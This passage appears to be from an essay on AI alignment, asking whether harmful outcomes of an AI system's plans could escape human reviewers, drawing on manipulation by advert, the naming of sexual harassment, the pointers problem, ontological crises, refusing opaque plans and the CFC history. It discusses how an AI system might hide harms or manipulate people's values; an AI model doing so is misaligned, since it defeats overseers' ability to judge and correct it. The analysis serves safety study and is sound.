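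An attacker could exploit this gap. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world shows someone a carefully chosen ten-second advert. Five years later, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them, and they find nothing wrong when they look back over those five years.

Christiano and colleagues propose comparing a future with others that would have seemed just as good in advance. Suppose a person could have seen any of 1,000 adverts, and in 999 of those futures they think that filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea. If they think it is a good idea in the remaining one, that suggests the advert manipulated them, even if nobody can explain how it worked.

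But the unusual future can be the good one. If most possible mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, ordinary air would be the exception, and the same comparison would count against it. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like the ones people are adapted to. They call the general idea plausible but don't know whether a system could answer all these questions about what might have happened.

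People can sometimes state a harm without being able to check for it. Most people could say in general terms that they don't want anyone to manipulate them into values they would now reject, but they couldn't recognise this manipulation when it happened.

### Harms without a name

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives an example of a harm that people had trouble describing. In the early 1970s, a professor at Cornell University repeatedly made unwanted sexual advances to Carmita Wood, who worked there. Wood became ill from the stress, failed to get a transfer and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she struggled to explain why she had left and gave personal reasons, and the office rejected her claim. She later met other women with similar experiences, and in 1975 they settled on the name "sexual harassment".

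The mechanism in this case was clear, but a benefits officer could have read a complete record of what the professor did and still called it flirting or a private matter. The missing concept would have grouped such acts as a wrong done to an employee. This supports the second premise, because more information about the events wouldn't necessarily have changed the verdict.

However, Wood knew that something was wrong. An investigator who had never heard of sexual harassment could still have asked whether women were unhappy in their jobs, how many had left and whose offices they had left. The women also developed the missing concept themselves by comparing their experiences, so this was a learnable concept gap. Reviewers of an AI system's plan could similarly ask the people it affects to describe any problem in their own words, instead of giving them a list of known harms to tick.

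That wouldn't work if the victims couldn't speak or nobody thought of them as victims. Christiano and colleagues note that people might need new concepts to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. An AI system could create or destroy billions of such beings while every human remained safe and happy. Reviewers might see what had happened and not realise that it was terrible. This is the most convincing example for the bottom right of the table, although people can at least say in general terms that they might be overlooking someone.

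### Standards nobody holds

A perverse outcome is one that people would reject if they understood it, so they must already have values that count against it, even if they haven't noticed the problem. If nobody holds the standard by which an outcome is bad, it may not be perverse.

Wentworth explains in *The Pointers Problem* how an outcome can be terrible by people's standards without anyone noticing. People care about what happens in the world, including to strangers they will never hear about, and not just about their own impression of it. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. If a genocide is taking place in one of them but none of the pictures show it, the person ranks the worlds equally. If a few pictures do include news reports of mass graves, the system may learn only that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

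A harder problem is that people's values refer to things in their own picture of the world, which may be wrong. Someone might want ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system should do about this. A plan might also not fit into a person's picture of the world at all. Wentworth gives the example of premodern thinkers, whose picture of the world might have had no place for genetic engineering. Their approval of a plan to edit genes wouldn't have meant much then.

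de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis when it happens to an AI system. Suppose a system's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines through the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, which doesn't treat atoms as clearly defined or fundamental objects. The system can't pursue its goal until it has worked out what the goal means in the new ontology.

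The paper's proposal is to translate the new states into old ones. Let U be a function that gives the value of each state in the old ontology, and let φ be a function that matches each state in the new ontology with one or more old states, with probabilities. The system can then value new states with the combined function

U ∘ φ,

which applies φ first and U second. It chooses φ, along with a translation in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible.

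In a small test, a system models its world as a corridor with four places, and its goal is to be at the right-hand end. The model is then updated to have five places. The best translation de Blanc found matches each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle place is matched with the old second or third, with about 50% probability each. The right-hand end still has a value of 1 and every other place a value of 0, so the goal is unchanged.

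A goal of standing in the third of the four places would have been harder to translate. The same φ would give the new fourth place a value of 1 and the middle about 0.5. But the old third place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and these are different places in the longer corridor. The original goal doesn't determine which of them should have the higher value.

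Human values probably include both kinds of case. People who learn quantum physics still know what they mean by a warm room, so a system that froze them would be doing something bad under any reasonable translation of their values. Where existing values don't settle whether an outcome is bad, it seems wrong to say that its badness is hidden from people, because they don't yet have a standard that would make it bad. Someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's values could disagree.

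Cognitive closure makes such judgements even harder. If people could never understand an outcome, asking whether they would reject it if they did means imagining minds quite unlike theirs, and different ways of enlarging a human mind might lead to different verdicts. It would still be unacceptable for an AI system to choose the translation that suited it and persuade people to adopt it. People can already object to that, as they can to the marketer's advert.

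### Refusing plans that nobody understands

A reviewer who lacks a concept might reject a good plan or approve a bad one. Yudkowsky's point 30 is about the difficulty of confirming that a plan is safe, but people could refuse every plan that nobody understands. They would then lose the benefits of some good plans, but they would avoid harm from plans they knew they didn't understand.

Refusing every opaque plan could mean losing large benefits. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 such plans, of which 990 would each bring benefits worth £1 million and the other ten would be equally harmful to one another. Refusing them all is better than carrying them all out only if each harmful plan would do more than £99 million of damage.

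Suppose reviewers can test for harms they know how to state, and the test catches nine of the ten bad plans but also rejects 99 good ones. Carrying out the rest would be worth £891 million minus D, the damage done by the remaining bad plan, which is better than refusing everything unless D is more than £891 million. A test that misses some harms can therefore be very useful when the damage is limited. If one of the plans could kill everyone, no realistic benefit would make up for it, and refusing everything looks much better.

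People have often accepted things they didn't understand. For example, doctors used general anaesthetics for over a century without a good account of how they work, and refusing them would have meant much painful surgery. The European Environment Agency recognises that too much precaution also leads to lost innovations and lines of research.

Yudkowsky objects that refusing opaque plans protects nobody from less careful developers. A sponge is harmless too, he writes, but it won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Members of the DeepMind team disagreed about this. Some thought that cooperation between AI companies, perhaps with help from more limited systems, could be enough. If so, people could safely refuse opaque plans.

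Another weakness of a rule against opaque plans is that it probably wouldn't have stopped CFCs. Engineers understood how the gas cooled a refrigerator, and they didn't know that they were missing anything. The rule works only when people recognise that they don't understand a plan, and an AI system could describe a dangerous plan in familiar terms.

Other precautions can help even when people don't notice what they don't know. The European Environment Agency recommends long-term monitoring, and using several technologies for the same purpose instead of letting one take over. If CFCs had been one of five equally common refrigerants, people would have understood their chemistry no better, but there would have been less of the gas in the air when Molina and Rowland worked it out.

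### Three meanings of "undetectable"

A missing concept is not enough to make a bad outcome undetectable in the strongest sense, where no amount of time or help would let the evaluator discover that it is bad. People may be able to learn the concept, or to describe the harm without it. To be undetectable in this sense, the harm would have to involve a concept permanently beyond them and leave no sign they could ever interpret. Such a case is hard to describe without making it doubtful that the outcome is bad by any human standard. The possible exception is harm to beings whose importance people could never grasp.

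An outcome can also be undetectable because the evaluator lacks the computing power to work out what the available evidence implies. Cryptography offers examples, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. An AI system's plan might similarly have consequences that follow from known laws of nature, but predicting them could require too much computation for anyone to carry out, even if people had every relevant concept.

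Finally, people may be unable to detect the harm before a deadline. This happened with CFCs, and it would happen in the SmartVault example if the budget for explanations ran out before anyone understood the attack. This sense is also the closest to what Yudkowsky claims. A learnable concept gap is enough to hide a harm in this sense. If the harm is irreversible, being able to discover it later makes little practical difference.

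The deadline depends on how quickly people put a new idea to use. CFCs took decades to reach a dangerous scale, which gave scientists time to discover the chemistry. If production had reached its 1970s level by 1935, much of the damage would probably have happened before that discovery. AI could shorten the time between inventing something and using it worldwide, but it could also speed up the research that reveals the harm. Suppose AI cut the time needed to discover the problem with CFCs from 44 years to two. That would be soon enough if CFCs took five years to reach worldwide use, but too late if they took one.
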